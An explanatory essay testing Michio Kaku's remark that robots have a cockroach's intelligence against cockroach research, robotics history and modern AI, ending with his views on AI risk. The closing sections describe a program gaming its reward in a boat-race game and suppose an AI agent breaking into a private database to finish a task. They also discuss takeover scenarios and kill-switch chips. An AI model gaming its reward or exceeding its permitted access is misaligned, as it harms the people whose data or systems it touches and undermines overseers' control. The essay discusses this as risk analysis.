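# Michio Kaku's remark that today's robots have the intelligence of a cockroach

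## What Kaku claims, and what a cockroach can do

Michio Kaku, born in 1947, is an American theoretical physicist who also writes and broadcasts about science for the general public. He has taught at the City College of New York since 1973. His faculty profile, City College of New York's *Michio Kaku*, credits him as a co-founder of string field theory, a branch of string theory, which attempts to explain every force of nature with tiny vibrating strings. He comes to AI as a popularizer rather than a researcher, through his books about the future and his interviews with people in the field.

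Since the late 1990s, Kaku has said that the most advanced robots are about as intelligent as a cockroach, a bug or an insect. The remark usually comes with three claims. The first is a ranking of the robots of the day. The second is a forecast, the animal ladder, in which machines climb from insect through mouse, rat or rabbit, and dog or cat to monkey and finally human. The third is that people needn't worry until machines get near the monkey, which Kaku puts decades away. Someone could accept the ranking and still expect the climb to take ten years, or reject the ranking and agree that the danger is distant. But the second and third claims both start from the ranking, so it needs checking first.

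### The theory behind the ranking

Kaku gave his reasons in 2014, the year he published *The Future of the Mind*. In the Nautilus interview *Michio Kaku Explains Consciousness for You*, he defined consciousness as the set of feedback loops needed to model one's place in space, one's relations with others and one's relation to time. By a feedback loop, he meant anything that measures some quantity and reacts to it. He borrowed the three parts from physics, where you locate an electron, work out how it interacts with other particles, and then predict where everything will go. Level one is the model of space, which reptiles have. Level two adds social relations, which monkeys have. Level three adds simulation of the future, which Kaku attributes only to humans.

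In a talk for Big Think, Kaku also proposed measuring consciousness in units, one for each feedback loop. He gave a thermostat one unit, a plant perhaps five, and an alligator several hundred for space alone. In *Today robots possess the intelligence of a beetle*, an extract from his later book *The Future of Humanity*, he gives a flower ten. He provides no method for either the plant or the flower figure. It's doubtful that anyone could count the loops in a real animal, since you would first have to decide whether a leg that adjusts to its load has one loop or one for every sensor in it.

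Kaku told Nautilus that robots are at level one, with "the intelligence of a cockroach", or of an insect or reptile. He said they have no emotions, don't understand a pecking order, and can simulate the future "only in one direction". His example in the Big Think talk is modelling the airflow over an aircraft wing. Software does this without a body, but Kaku often uses "robot" loosely enough to include it.

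The clearest case is Watson, the IBM question-answering program that beat two champions on the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Kaku called it a robot and said it had no self-awareness, which he defines as putting yourself into your own model of space, society and time. He said Watson did not know that it was a computer or that it had won, which seems right. But he also credited it with "understanding space", though it had no body, no senses and no surroundings to navigate. By his own definition, it is doubtful that Watson reached level one.

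The levels fit animals poorly too. Kaku ties them to brain anatomy, with a reptilian brain at the back, a "monkey brain" in the middle and a planning brain at the front. This is the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's triune brain theory, which *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* (2022) rejects as outdated and inaccurate. *Art therapy and neuroscience* (2024) explains that reptiles have counterparts of the structures MacLean thought arrived with mammals, though their size and proportion differ. An insect's brain has yet another layout, so the anatomy gives no reason to put a cockroach on the same level as an alligator.

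The boundaries between levels are also blurry. Alligators, Kaku's standard example of level one, guard their nests and carry their young. American cockroaches spend the day in groups, according to *The role of personality variation, plasticity and social facilitation in cockroach aggregation* (2018). At the top of the scale, *Consciousness*, a 2015 paper on which creatures have experiences, reports long-range planning in primates, rodents and other orders.

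The ranking can still be useful to a lay audience. The robots of 2014 were bad at emotion, social behavior and planning, and a listener could take "cockroach" as shorthand for that. But the comparison also misleadingly implies that they were as good as a cockroach at the things cockroaches do.

### The animal itself

Most of the research concerns the American cockroach, *Periplaneta americana*. *Arthropod spatial cognition* (Pfeffer and Wolf, 2020) lists about 1.2 million neurons for its brain, about 810,000 for a worker honeybee's and 340,000 for a housefly's. The usual estimate for a human brain is 86 billion, roughly 70,000 times the cockroach's total. These numbers are less certain than they look. The same paper gives the fruit fly around 100,000 neurons, but a year later *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji, Potter and Louis, 2021) reported a count of about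 199,000.

Neuron counts are also a weak guide to ability. Bigger bodies need more neurons just to run their muscles and sense organs, and ability depends a lot on how the neurons are connected. Some wasps fly, mate and search for hosts with 10,000 brain cells or fewer, so "the intelligence of an insect" covers at least a hundredfold range in brain size. Kaku's grouping of insects with reptiles has some support, since Pfeffer and Wolf judge the honeybee's abilities comparable to those of some reptiles. But the honeybee is one of the cleverer insects, and Kaku's level one also includes fruit flies and mosquitoes.

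Cockroaches are hard to stamp on because they sense moving air and flee from it. Two appendages at the insect's rear, the cerci, carry fine hairs that bend in a faint draught. Nerve cells attached to these hairs excite seven pairs of giant neurons, which carry the signal forward towards the legs. The cockroach then turns away from the wind and runs, first moving about 58 milliseconds after a puff of air.

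Camhi, Tom and Volman (1978), in *The Escape Behavior of the Cockroach Periplaneta americana*, tested whether this reflex saves cockroaches from predators. They put 66 cockroaches, one at a time, into an arena with a hungry toad. Some had wax over their cerci, some had wax on the belly as a control, and some had no wax. The untreated insects escaped 24 of 44 strikes and the controls escaped 17 of 36. Those with waxed cerci escaped 2 of 24, and both escapes were by the same insect, whose wax may have slipped. In the filmed escapes, the cockroach began to turn an average of 17 milliseconds before the toad's tongue appeared. It was reacting to the air that the lunging toad pushed forward.

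A cockroach's escape is more than a fixed reflex. For *Cockroaches Keep Predators Guessing by Using Preferred Escape Trajectories* (2008), Domenici, Booth and colleagues startled five cockroaches 75 to 93 times each, and another 86 once each. The insects favoured about four directions, at roughly 90, 120, 150 and 180 degrees from the wind, so a predator can't learn which way the next escape will go. The researchers did not know how the nervous system produces this pattern. Some of the animal's skill comes from its body rather than its nervous system. In *Transition by head-on collision* (2018), running cockroaches mostly got onto a wall by crashing into it head first and letting the body's mechanics turn them upward.

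Cockroaches also learn, which counts against Kaku's claim to Big Think that "Animals have not much of a memory". In *Cockroaches Show Individuality in Learning and Memory During Classical and Operant Conditioning*, Arican, Bulk and colleagues (2020) let cockroaches choose between the two arms of a T-shaped maze. Whichever arm an insect entered first became the punished side, and each time it went there, it got five minutes of bright light, which cockroaches dislike. From the third trial onward, the group avoided the punished side significantly more often than expected by chance. A second group had only three trials and showed no clear learning during them, yet preferred the safe side a day later. Individuals varied a lot, and in a separate test with odours a substantial share never learned.

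Watanabe and Mizunami (2007), in *Pavlov's Cockroach*, repeated Pavlov's conditioning experiment with cockroaches. They presented peppermint odour just before sugar solution five times. Half an hour later, peppermint alone made a group of 23 cockroaches salivate, and it had the same effect on another group of 16 after a day. Peppermint had no such effect when the sugar had come first in training, so the insects had learned that peppermint predicts sugar. A review by Mizunami, Yokohari and Takahata (2004), *Further exploration into the adaptive design of the arthropod “microbrain”*, reports odour memories that lasted at least four weeks after three training sessions.

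The experiments closest to Kaku's level one are on spatial learning. Mizunami, Weibrecht and Strausfeld (1998), in *Mushroom bodies of the cockroach*, adapted a test that psychologists had designed for rats. A cockroach had to find a target it could not see, using only distant visual landmarks, and individuals improved quickly. Damage to the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures that handle learning in insects, abolished this ability, though the injured animals could still walk to a visible target. Pomaville and Lent (2018), in *Multiple Representations of Space by the Cockroach, Periplaneta americana*, found two kinds of spatial memory after only five training trials, one for a light's position relative to the insect's body and one for the angle between two lights.

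Kaku is right that a cockroach has some sort of model of space, but the idea that robots had matched it looks wrong. A cockroach does much better than the robots he described. He told Big Think that robots "can barely see what's around them", and in *The Future of Humanity* he wrote that most of the best machines can barely get around an empty room.

### Why one scale fails

Two quite different machines are useful comparisons for the cockroach. One is Honda's ASIMO as it was in 2010, a humanoid robot, meaning one shaped roughly like a human. The other is a large language model of 2026, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, which learns to produce and work with language from very large amounts of text.

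| Ability | Cockroach | ASIMO, 2010 | Language model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge a sudden strike | Yes, about half the time | No | No body |
| Find a hidden spot from landmarks | Yes | Only with a map from its engineers | Can reason about a map, but has no location |
| Learn from a few trials and remember the next day | Yes, though some individuals fail | Narrowly, such as a new face | Within a conversation; the next day only if the software keeps notes |
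| Follow an instruction in words | No | Yes, from a limited set | Yes |
| Write a working computer program | No | No | Yes |

There is no obvious way to rank these columns. A single ranking works when whatever is ranked higher can do more or less everything that those below it can, but here the cockroach does better in the top rows and worse in the bottom ones. Weighting the rows and adding up the scores would produce a ranking, but the result would depend on the weights, and the table gives no basis for deciding how much dodging should count relative to writing computer programs.

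Kaku's order doesn't hold even if, as he could reply, it ranks kinds of model rather than skills. A language model can discuss a family quarrel and plan next month, which belong to levels two and three, but it has no position in space to keep track of, so it seems to have skipped the first level. By Kaku's own standard, its fluent talk about people and plans should count for a good deal. Asked whether a robot could understand redness, he told Nautilus that once a robot can talk about redness far better than any human, "the question becomes irrelevant". He would contradict that position if he objected that talking about people and plans is not the same as understanding them.

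### Where the comparison came from

Roboticists compared their machines with animals before Kaku did, and their comparisons were more specific. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University compared computing power. He estimated that a computer would need about 1,000 million instructions per second to match the human retina at detecting edges and motion. The whole brain weighs around 75,000 times as much as the retina's nerve tissue, so he multiplied by a round 100,000 to get 100 million million instructions per second for a human brain. He scaled this figure down in proportion for smaller brains. In the late 1990s he expected robots comparable to a lizard by about 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. Kaku predicts a similar sequence on a slower timetable. Moravec's figures covered only hardware, however, and a computer with a lizard's processing power would still need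 someone to work out the program before it could behave like a lizard.

Rodney Brooks of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology based his robot designs on insects. His six-legged robot Genghis, from 1989, climbed over obstacles and followed people by their body heat. Its 57 simple control units linked its sensors to its legs, and their interactions produced walking without a central model of the world. Kaku's theory treats feedback loops as the parts of a model, so Genghis, which had many loops but no central model, is an odd case for it. Brooks also considered insect-level behaviour an ambitious target that most of AI had failed to reach.

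Both men were responding to the fact that, by the 1980s, programs could play strong chess while robots struggled to cross a room. In 1979 the Stanford Cart, a robot Moravec had worked on, took about five hours to cross a room with some chairs in the way. Moravec's paradox, which he set out in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, is that perception and movement are harder for machines than the tasks people regard as intellectual. He argued that natural selection has refined animals' ability to see and move over hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort. If that's correct, Kaku was wrong to use the cockroach as a low standard for robots. By 2014 Watson could already answer general-knowledge questions, which no insect can do, but a robot that could run, hide and find its way about like a cockroach would have been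 a major achievement.

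## The Mars rover of the 1990s and the humanoid robots of 2010

The earliest known use of the cockroach remark is in Kaku's *Technological Notes* (1999), a column the British newspaper the Independent ran on 12 March under the headline "Computers with no common sense". The column also advertised the paperback of *Visions* (1999), Kaku's survey of the science of the coming century, which had come out eight days earlier. The first edition of *Visions* (1997) had come out two years before the paperback.

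In *Visions*, Kaku discussed the Mars rover in two places and praised it in both, without mentioning a cockroach's intelligence. He wrote that NASA had modelled the rover on Attila, a six-legged robot that Brooks had built at MIT. He likened Attila to an oversized cockroach, but he meant this as praise, because Attila learned to walk by trial and error and got around obstacles that stalled much larger robots. In an earlier version of his theory of consciousness, he put future Mars probes on the second of three levels, together with the whole animal kingdom. He used a fish to represent robots in general.

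By 1999 Kaku was arguing against people who expected robots to surpass humans by 2050. He attributed this forecast to scientists at Carnegie Mellon, who he said even considered it an evolutionary duty to prepare the way for super-intelligent robots. He named nobody, but the description fits Moravec. In *Rise of the Robots*, published in Scientific American, Moravec predicted that robot brains would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. Other writers were making similar claims. Miller (1999), in *When humans are obsolete*, counted three new books about machines more intelligent than people.

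Kaku replied, with some justification, that such claims "have been made before, with laughable results". American Heritage (2001) quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT predicting in 1967 that artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. Herbert Simon, another prominent computer scientist, predicted that machines would be able to do any human job by 1985.

Kaku then gave three obstacles. Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power, would collapse well before 2050, because by 2020 transistors would be too small for silicon to hold its structure. Computers also lacked common-sense facts, such as that water is wet or that mothers are older than their children, and a robot would need several hundred million of them to reason like a child. Finally, computers couldn't see very well. His example was the rover, which he wrote had "the intelligence of a retarded cockroach", since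 a cockroach at least flees when someone spots it. He imagined a Martian swatting the rover with a tentacle, which the rover would mistake for a rock for several hours.

### What the rover could do

The rover, Sojourner, landed on 4 July 1997. According to NASA's *Mars Pathfinder Rover Description*, its processor ran about 100,000 instructions per second. Scaling Moravec's figure for the human brain by neuron count gives a cockroach, with 1.2 million neurons, roughly 1.4 billion instructions per second, or 14,000 times as many. The estimate is crude, but the gap is wide enough that Kaku's ranking of this robot looks fair, or even generous.

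The rover was also slow. NASA's technical description gives its top speed as 0.4 metres a minute, and a figure in *25 Years Ago*, NASA's history of the mission, works out at 0.6. Over 83 days the rover covered 330 feet, about 100 metres, and never went more than 39 feet from its lander. A cockroach at full speed, about 1.5 metres a second, would cover 100 metres in just over a minute.

The tentacle story is less accurate. Sojourner drove in short steps. At each stop it shone laser stripes ahead, used its cameras to check for obstacles, and steered around them towards a goal that an engineer had picked on a screen. A tentacle in its path would have counted as an obstacle at the next stop, and the rover would have tried to drive around it. It couldn't have distinguished the tentacle from a rock, because it had no program for telling obstacles apart. The engineers were the ones who needed several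 hours, because they planned each day's driving from pictures taken at the end of the day before. The radio delay, which Kaku put at roughly ten minutes, was a small part of that time.

Kaku wrote about Sojourner in the present tense, but NASA had lost contact with it on 27 September 1997, more than 17 months before the column appeared.

A bigger problem is his claim that Sojourner was one of the most advanced robots. It was an experiment planned to last seven Martian days, and it had to drive on about 10 watts and survive nights at −110 degrees Celsius. Its single processor handled some 70 sensor channels, while Attila, by Kaku's account, had ten computers and 150 sensors. Carnegie Mellon, the university he was mocking, had a far better example of machine vision. In 1995 its Navlab 5, a minivan with a camera, steered itself for 98 percent of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego while two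 researchers worked the pedals. Two years later, Kaku wrote in *Visions* that driving a car was "out of the question for the most powerful robot".

Even a perfect example would have done little for his argument, because the forecasters he was answering agreed that robots in 1999 were poor. They disagreed with him about how quickly robots would improve, and the abilities of one rover have almost no bearing on that.

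### Six hours to cross a room

On 29 September 2010, Big Think recorded Kaku answering a viewer who had asked whether quantum computing would make self-aware AI more likely. He said that the most advanced robots, some of them built in Japan and at MIT, had the collective intelligence of "a lobotomized, mentally challenged cockroach". He said they took about six hours to walk across a room, and that they saw lines, circles, squares and triangles but didn't recognize chairs, tables or people.

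ASIMO was the best-known robot built in Japan. According to Honda, the model it introduced in 2005 walked at 2.7 kilometres an hour and ran at 6 kilometres an hour. At its walking speed, ASIMO would cross a six-metre room in eight seconds, while Sojourner at its top speed would have needed at most a quarter of an hour.

Kaku knew about ASIMO. Less than four months before the interview, he called it "quite sophisticated" in *Will humanoid robots ever approach the vastness of human intelligence?* (Kaku, 2010) and repeated Honda's statement that it could interpret people's postures and gestures and move in response. He had also presented the BBC's *The Intelligence Revolution* (2007), a television programme that showed ASIMO walking, object-recognition research at MIT, and a car that steered itself with laser sensors and the power of eight desktop computers.

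His description does fit an older machine. In *Visions*, he wrote that Shakey, a wheeled robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in 1969, could recognise only geometric objects and took hours to cross a room. In his 2010 answer, he repeated both details as facts about the latest robots. Kaku may have been exaggerating for a laugh, but viewers had no way of knowing that his description fit a robot from about forty years earlier.

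He was closer to the truth about recognising objects. In the first ImageNet competition, held that year, programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per photograph. The best entry got 72 percent right. Programs could therefore do much more than see lines and circles, and ordinary cameras could already find faces, but a robot that misidentified a quarter of its surroundings would be hard to trust in a living room. When Honda first gave ASIMO face recognition, in 2002, the robot could tell apart only about ten people.

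Navigation was improving faster than Kaku implied. Ten days after the interview, Google revealed that its experimental cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads with only occasional human control.

### The end of silicon

Kaku's forecast that transistors would approach the size of DNA coils by 2020 was good. The DNA double helix is two nanometres wide, and the thinnest parts of the latest transistors measure several nanometres. But silicon did not fail at that scale, and Silicon Valley did not become the "Rust Belt" he thought possible.

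He had made a similar mistake before. In *Visions*, he wrote that silicon components could not shrink much below 0.1 micron (100 nanometres), but manufacturers had passed that limit by 2004. In 2010 he told Big Think that Moore's law might collapse in 10 or 15 years, which moved the predicted date to between 2020 and 2025. That period has passed, and nearly all computer chips, including those that run AI, are still made of silicon.

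Kaku was partly right, because progress did slow. The clock speeds of individual processors have hardly risen since about 2005, and doublings now take longer than 18 months. Chip makers got around this partly by changing the shape of the transistor and partly by putting many processors side by side. Graphics chips, originally made for video games, took the second approach furthest and turned out to suit AI very well.

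In the column, Kaku put the brain's speed at 500 trillion bytes per second and said that chips would reach it by 2050 if Moore's law held, which he doubted. His figure in *Visions* is 40 times lower, and he expected desktop computers to match it by 2040. The two dates are consistent, because a factor of 40 adds about eight years at one doubling every 18 months. "Bytes per second" is a loose measure of computation, but if it means operations on single bytes, Nvidia's A100 chip could do 624 trillion of them per second. The A100 came out in 2020, the year Kaku had expected silicon chips to reach their limits.

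### Learning to see

Researchers overcame the vision obstacle first. Kaku explained in *Visions* that robots of the 1990s compared a camera image, dot by dot, with images in their memory. This could take hours or days, and it failed if a face was turned by a few degrees. Nobody could write rules for recognizing every chair from every angle.

The solution was to train neural networks instead of writing rules. A neural network is a large set of simple units linked by adjustable numbers called weights. To train one, a program feeds it a labelled photograph and compares its output with the label. The program then calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and changes them all slightly. After many passes through a million or so photographs, units near the input respond to edges, and those further along respond to things like wheels and faces.

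In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered a network of this kind in the ImageNet competition. They had trained it for less than a week on two graphics cards made for gamers. It got 85 percent of the photographs right, against 74 percent for the runner-up. By 2015 a network from Microsoft had reached 96 percent, slightly better than a person who had practised the task. ImageNet photographs are easier to interpret than a cluttered room, but the method also works outside competitions. In 2026 Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers around several American cities, using neural networks to interpret data from their cameras, lasers and radar.

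Kaku had written about this approach in *Visions*, where he devoted several pages to neural networks and described them as a new way to attack the vision problem. One of his examples, a network from the 1980s, learned to read English aloud by correcting its own mistakes. He left neural networks out of the column, which presents vision as a reason to doubt the forecasters.

### Common sense without the statements

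Kaku's figure of several hundred million statements resembles the target of Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down everything that people take for granted, such as that nothing can be in two places at once. According to *Visions*, Cyc had 10 million entries after ten years, and Lenat hoped for 100 million. Two short sentences, about Napoleon's death and Wellington's sadness at it, had taken three months. At a million entries a year, Kaku's several hundred million would have taken centuries, so he was right to think that nobody would get there by hand.

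Kaku mistakenly assumed that computers needed people to enter common-sense statements. A large language model gets its common sense by learning to predict the next word across trillions of words of text. A training program adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next word more likely. One example in *Visions* is a computer that is told that all ducks can fly and that a duck called Charlie is dead, and concludes that Charlie is dead and can fly. Ordinary writing seldom describes dead ducks flying, so a model that predicted it would usually be wrong, and training would make the error less likely without anyone entering a rule about dead ducks.

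Lenat used the sentences "Mary saw a bicycle in the store window. She wanted it" as a test case. A reader knows that Mary wanted the bicycle, not the window. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 87.5 percent of a large set of similar puzzles, which researchers had filtered to remove the easy ones. People score about 94 percent. The models of 2026 can handle every example in Kaku's column, and they hold long conversations on everyday subjects, which require this kind of knowledge.

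Kaku reasonably wrote that people get common sense from experience, which computers lack. Language models get around this problem by learning from the large amount of experience that people have written down. Lenat had hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading, but language models could learn from text without being given that knowledge first.

### The dates still to come

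In the newspaper, Kaku predicted that by 2050 people would talk to computers in "a highly stylised and simple English". ChatGPT could converse in ordinary written English in November 2022, 27 years earlier, and spoken conversation followed within two years. His book *Visions* forecast "relatively interesting conversations" with robots by 2050, which was less cautious and more accurate.

His predictions about small computers were more accurate. He expected chips in watches, clothes, jewellery, appliances and perhaps the human body by 2050, and most of these are already on sale. However, even the simplest radio tags still cost more than the fraction of a penny he expected. He also predicted that there would be no robot butlers or maids by 2050, which is still 24 years away, and household robots are only now reaching their first customers.

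On both occasions, Kaku made an exception for the quantum computer, a machine that calculates with the quantum states of particles such as atoms. He ended the column by conceding that the forecasters might be right after all if physicists could invent one. In 2010 he called it "the wildcard" and said that it could change the entire landscape of AI, though the record quantum calculation at the time was three times five. The exception makes his forecasts harder to refute, but it doesn't explain why they failed, since ChatGPT, the ImageNet winners and Waymo's taxis all run on silicon chips.

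## The Musk and Zuckerberg dispute, and the point at which robots become dangerous

In September 2010, on the same day Kaku described the lobotomized cockroach, Big Think asked him whether he believed in the coming singularity, the supposed moment when machines overtake human intelligence. He said machines were "as smart as insects" and would later match mice, then dogs and cats, and probably monkeys by the end of the century. Because monkeys make their own plans and don't have to listen to anyone, he said, people should at that point put a chip in the machines' brains to shut them off if they "get murderous thoughts".

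Kaku was less sure of this than later versions of his remark suggest. He mentioned a meeting of AI researchers whose guesses for when the singularity would arrive ranged from 20 years to 1,000, with some saying never, and his own answer was "I don't know". He also said machines could conceivably be as smart as people by the end of the century, then moments later predicted that they would reach the level of a monkey by then. Later versions mostly kept the monkey prediction and left out the possibility of human-level intelligence.

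Kaku gave similar dates over the next two years. In April 2011, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Is this sci fi*, he expected the chips to become necessary around 2100. He told Der Spiegel (2012) that ASIMO had the intelligence of a cockroach and that mouse robots would start to appear in "10, 20, 30 years", followed by rabbits, cats, dogs and finally monkeys, maybe by the end of the century. That puts the first mouse robots between 2022 and 2042. He illustrated the intelligence of mice by saying that they scurry around, hide behind things and look for food. Cockroaches do all of that too, so it's unclear what a robot would have to do to progress from cockroach to mouse intelligence.

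### Kaku as an alarmist

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to check them all, so DeepMind had trained neural networks to judge positions and pick out promising moves. Kaku told the broadcaster CNBC that AlphaGo was new because it "learns a little bit", though it had no self-awareness. He found it reasonable to think, as in the *Terminator* films, that the internet might one day become self-aware and decide that people are in the way, as an ant hill is in the way of a ten-lane highway. But he expected this to become a serious question only by the end of the century, and said it was "way too early to run for the hills".

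The software engineer Brendan Dixon took Kaku's remarks as scaremongering, though most people would probably find them reassuring. In *How Likely Is a "Terminator" Future?*, he called Kaku the latest supporter of the "Terminator is coming" mantra. He conceded that Kaku expected few people now alive to see it happen, but objected to the reasoning. He argued that AlphaGo "learned" only in the sense that a mathematical procedure adjusted the connections in a network until it played better, and that getting from there to computers that pave over humanity took "a leap of faith worthy of a committed mystic". He was more worried that nobody can predict how or when such systems will fail, which matters once they control anything that lives depend on.

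Dixon's doubts about machine minds went further than Kaku's. That August, in the Intelligent Design the Future podcast episode *Artificial Intelligence vs. the Human Brain* (2016), he argued that the comparison between brains and computers is so inadequate as to be false. He was right that a victory at Go is poor evidence for machines with aims of their own. But later results have weakened his dismissal of how the Go program learned. Developers also train language models by adjusting connections, and these models can converse and write software, so the simplicity of the procedure is little evidence of its limits.

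### Agreeing with both billionaires

Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg argued publicly about the dangers of AI in July 2017. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, had told American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilization and that they should regulate it before something went wrong. Lui (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’* that Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called such talk irresponsible while answering questions on live video. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Kaku discussed the dispute on CNN International on 25 July.

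Kaku said for at least a year that both men were right. AI would bring jobs and prosperity for decades, as Zuckerberg said, and could become dangerous by the end of the century, as Musk said. In a Big Think video on the dispute, he said the robots of the day had the intelligence of "a rather stupid cockroach", and in Curiosity Daily's *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, in March 2018, that of "a stupid cockroach". He also said both men were right in New Atlas' *Dr. Michio Kaku on science, the future and the new space race* and in an interview with Hiraga for the Pacific Citizen, a Japanese American newspaper, where he put the crisis "perhaps a century away".

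But the two billionaires also disagreed about what to do in 2017. *Kaku on Musk-Zuckerberg AI Debate* (2017), a notice on Michio Kaku's website about his CNN appearance, describes Musk as wanting to sound the alarm and bring in regulators immediately. Kaku agreed with Musk that the danger was real, but he agreed with Zuckerberg that dealing with it could wait. In May 2018 he told the Russian state news agency Sputnik that he saw "no need for a fail-safe system" in the coming decades, because robots don't know they are robots (*By the End of This Century Robots Could Become Self-Aware*, 2018).

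Kaku was more careful in *The Future of Humanity*, which came out that February. He wrote that nobody knows when robots will become self-aware, and he wanted people to take up the question now, before the survival of settlers on Mars depends on what robots decide. People can study a fail-safe long before installing one, so the book and the Sputnik interview don't strictly contradict each other, but they convey different degrees of urgency.

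Also in February 2018, Kaku answered questions from the public on Reddit. Someone asked whether AI would make human labor and intelligence obsolete. *Robots will need 'chipping' to stop murderous thoughts* (Rivers, 2018) reports his reply that robots had "the intelligence of a bug" and could barely walk across a room. He said that picking up garbage, fixing a toilet, building a house and solving a crime were far beyond them. He was right that robots could not fix a toilet, but his remark about walking understated their abilities, as three months earlier the American company Boston Dynamics had released a video of its humanoid robot Atlas doing a backflip. The rest of his answer was the ladder and the chip, which the newspapers picked up. Rivers, writing for the British tabloid the Daily Star, called it "harrowing", and the Russian broadcaster RT ran a similarly alarming headline, *Fear robots,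 not aliens* (2018).

Kaku made one exception to his long timetable. "The only immediate danger is automatic killing machines," he told Creighton in *Powerful predictions for the future from a leading physicist*. At the time, military drones killed particular targets on the orders of a human supervisor. Kaku feared a drone that could recognise the human form and had permission to fire by itself, because it might keep shooting after a mistake or a short circuit. Musk shared this worry. In 2017, as RT noted, he and more than a hundred other technology leaders called on the United Nations to ban such weapons. Kaku never denied the risk of a robot takeover. He used the cockroach remark to argue that it was a long way off.

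His case for waiting has five premises:

1. The best robots have the intelligence of an insect.
2. They are climbing the animal ladder slowly.
3. They become dangerous when they become self-aware.
4. That happens at about the level of a monkey, late this century.
5. A chip can then hold them in check until some time in the 22nd century.

The insect ranking fails because animals and machines don't fit on a single scale, but the other premises could still be roughly true.

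### How long the climb takes

"Progress in this area is very slow," Kaku told Curiosity Daily. By his own account there had been almost none, since he put robots at the level of a cockroach in 1999 and still did in 2018. On Reddit, he listed five steps beyond the cockroach: mouse, rat, cat, dog and monkey. If robots were to reach the monkey's level by 2100 at a steady pace, each step would take about 20 years, and they would reach the mouse's level around 2019. By 2018, Kaku should have either said that robots were close to the level of a mouse or pushed back the date for the monkey. He did neither, so he seems to have been repeating a good line rather than keeping track of robots.

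According to a well-known argument, the climb could also speed up dramatically near the top. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher on AI risk, asked whether AI would really cross the whole gap "from amoeba to village idiot" and then stop at human genius (quoted in Shermer, 2017, *Apocalypse A.I*). The village idiot and the genius have brains of the same design and about the same size, so they are almost in the same place on a scale that starts with an amoeba. People think of them as far apart because they mostly compare humans with other humans.

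Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, used a ladder of intelligence much like Kaku's in a 2015 talk. AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, and many more to reach that of a chimpanzee and then a village idiot. A few moments later it passes Edward Witten, the most celebrated of Kaku's fellow string theorists. Bostrom had explained why in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A system's rate of improvement equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of improving it further. As long as people do the designing, the effort grows slowly. Once the system does most of the design work itself, every improvement also adds to the effort. If the effort is proportional to the system's intelligence *I* and the difficulty *R* stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *cI*/*R*, where *c* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. If the difficulty rises faster than the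 effort, progress slows instead.

Bostrom's account is compatible with Kaku's slow start, but they differ about what happens after robots reach a monkey's intelligence. Kaku's plan assumes that people will then have time to fit chips and see how they work. If the remaining steps take a year or two, starting at that point is too late. In *The Future of Humanity*, Kaku describes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of robots that improve themselves, each generation surpassing the one before, but he doesn't seem to use it when he estimates when robots will reach each level of intelligence.

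Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, criticized this argument in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017). He argued that intelligence is not a single quantity, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He also pointed out that thinking alone doesn't produce knowledge. A brilliant machine would still have to run experiments, and faster thinking wouldn't shorten a clinical trial. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, expected progress to come from many modest innovations spread across many firms, which would make it hard for one system to leap ahead of the rest.

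If Kelly is right about the scale, Kaku's ladder and Bostrom's are both wrong. A machine could still do great harm by being much better than people at a few things, such as breaking into computers. The point about experiments is a better objection to an overnight jump, but it only stretches Bostrom's "moments" to months or years, still far short of Kaku's century. Since 2018 software has improved far faster than Kaku expected, though not overnight. Robots that have to use their hands have improved more slowly, so his pessimism about them looks more justified.

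### Does danger wait for self-awareness?

In *The Future of Humanity*, Kaku argues that self-awareness is the turning point because a self-aware robot could choose its own goals instead of accepting the ones its programmers gave it. To illustrate that today's robots lack self-awareness, he usually says that you could slap the most advanced one on the back and it wouldn't know what you had done. He told Curiosity Daily that monkeys are self-aware, meaning that they know they aren't human.

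This conflicts with his own theory of consciousness, in which self-awareness means placing yourself in a model of the future, and only humans model the future. By that definition a monkey isn't self-aware, and the threshold should be at the human level. Experiments haven't settled whether monkeys are self-aware. In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup put dye on chimpanzees' faces and found that they used a mirror to examine the marks. The monkeys he tested did not, though later researchers trained some macaques to do it.

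A bigger problem is that a machine can do harm without being self-aware. Stephen Hawking told Reddit users in 2015 that the real risk "isn't malice but competence" (collected in the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking*, 2015). His example was someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant without hating ants. Kaku made the same point with his highway example, and again on Reddit with the Martians in *The War of the Worlds*, who didn't hate humans but found them in the way. In the same session he proposed a chip that reacts to murderous thoughts, but it wouldn't stop the highway builders, because they have no such thoughts.

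A machine can cause harm without being self-aware if it has the ability to do so and someone has specified its goal badly. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program that nobody would call self-aware to play a boat-racing video game. It rewarded the program for points, assuming that points would go with winning. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets as they reappeared. It crashed, caught fire and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. This was harmless in a game, but a program that runs a power station could fail in the same way.

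The risk grows with AI agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions. If someone tells an agent to collect some figures but forgets to tell it to stay out of private databases, it might break into one to get them, even without knowing that it is a machine.

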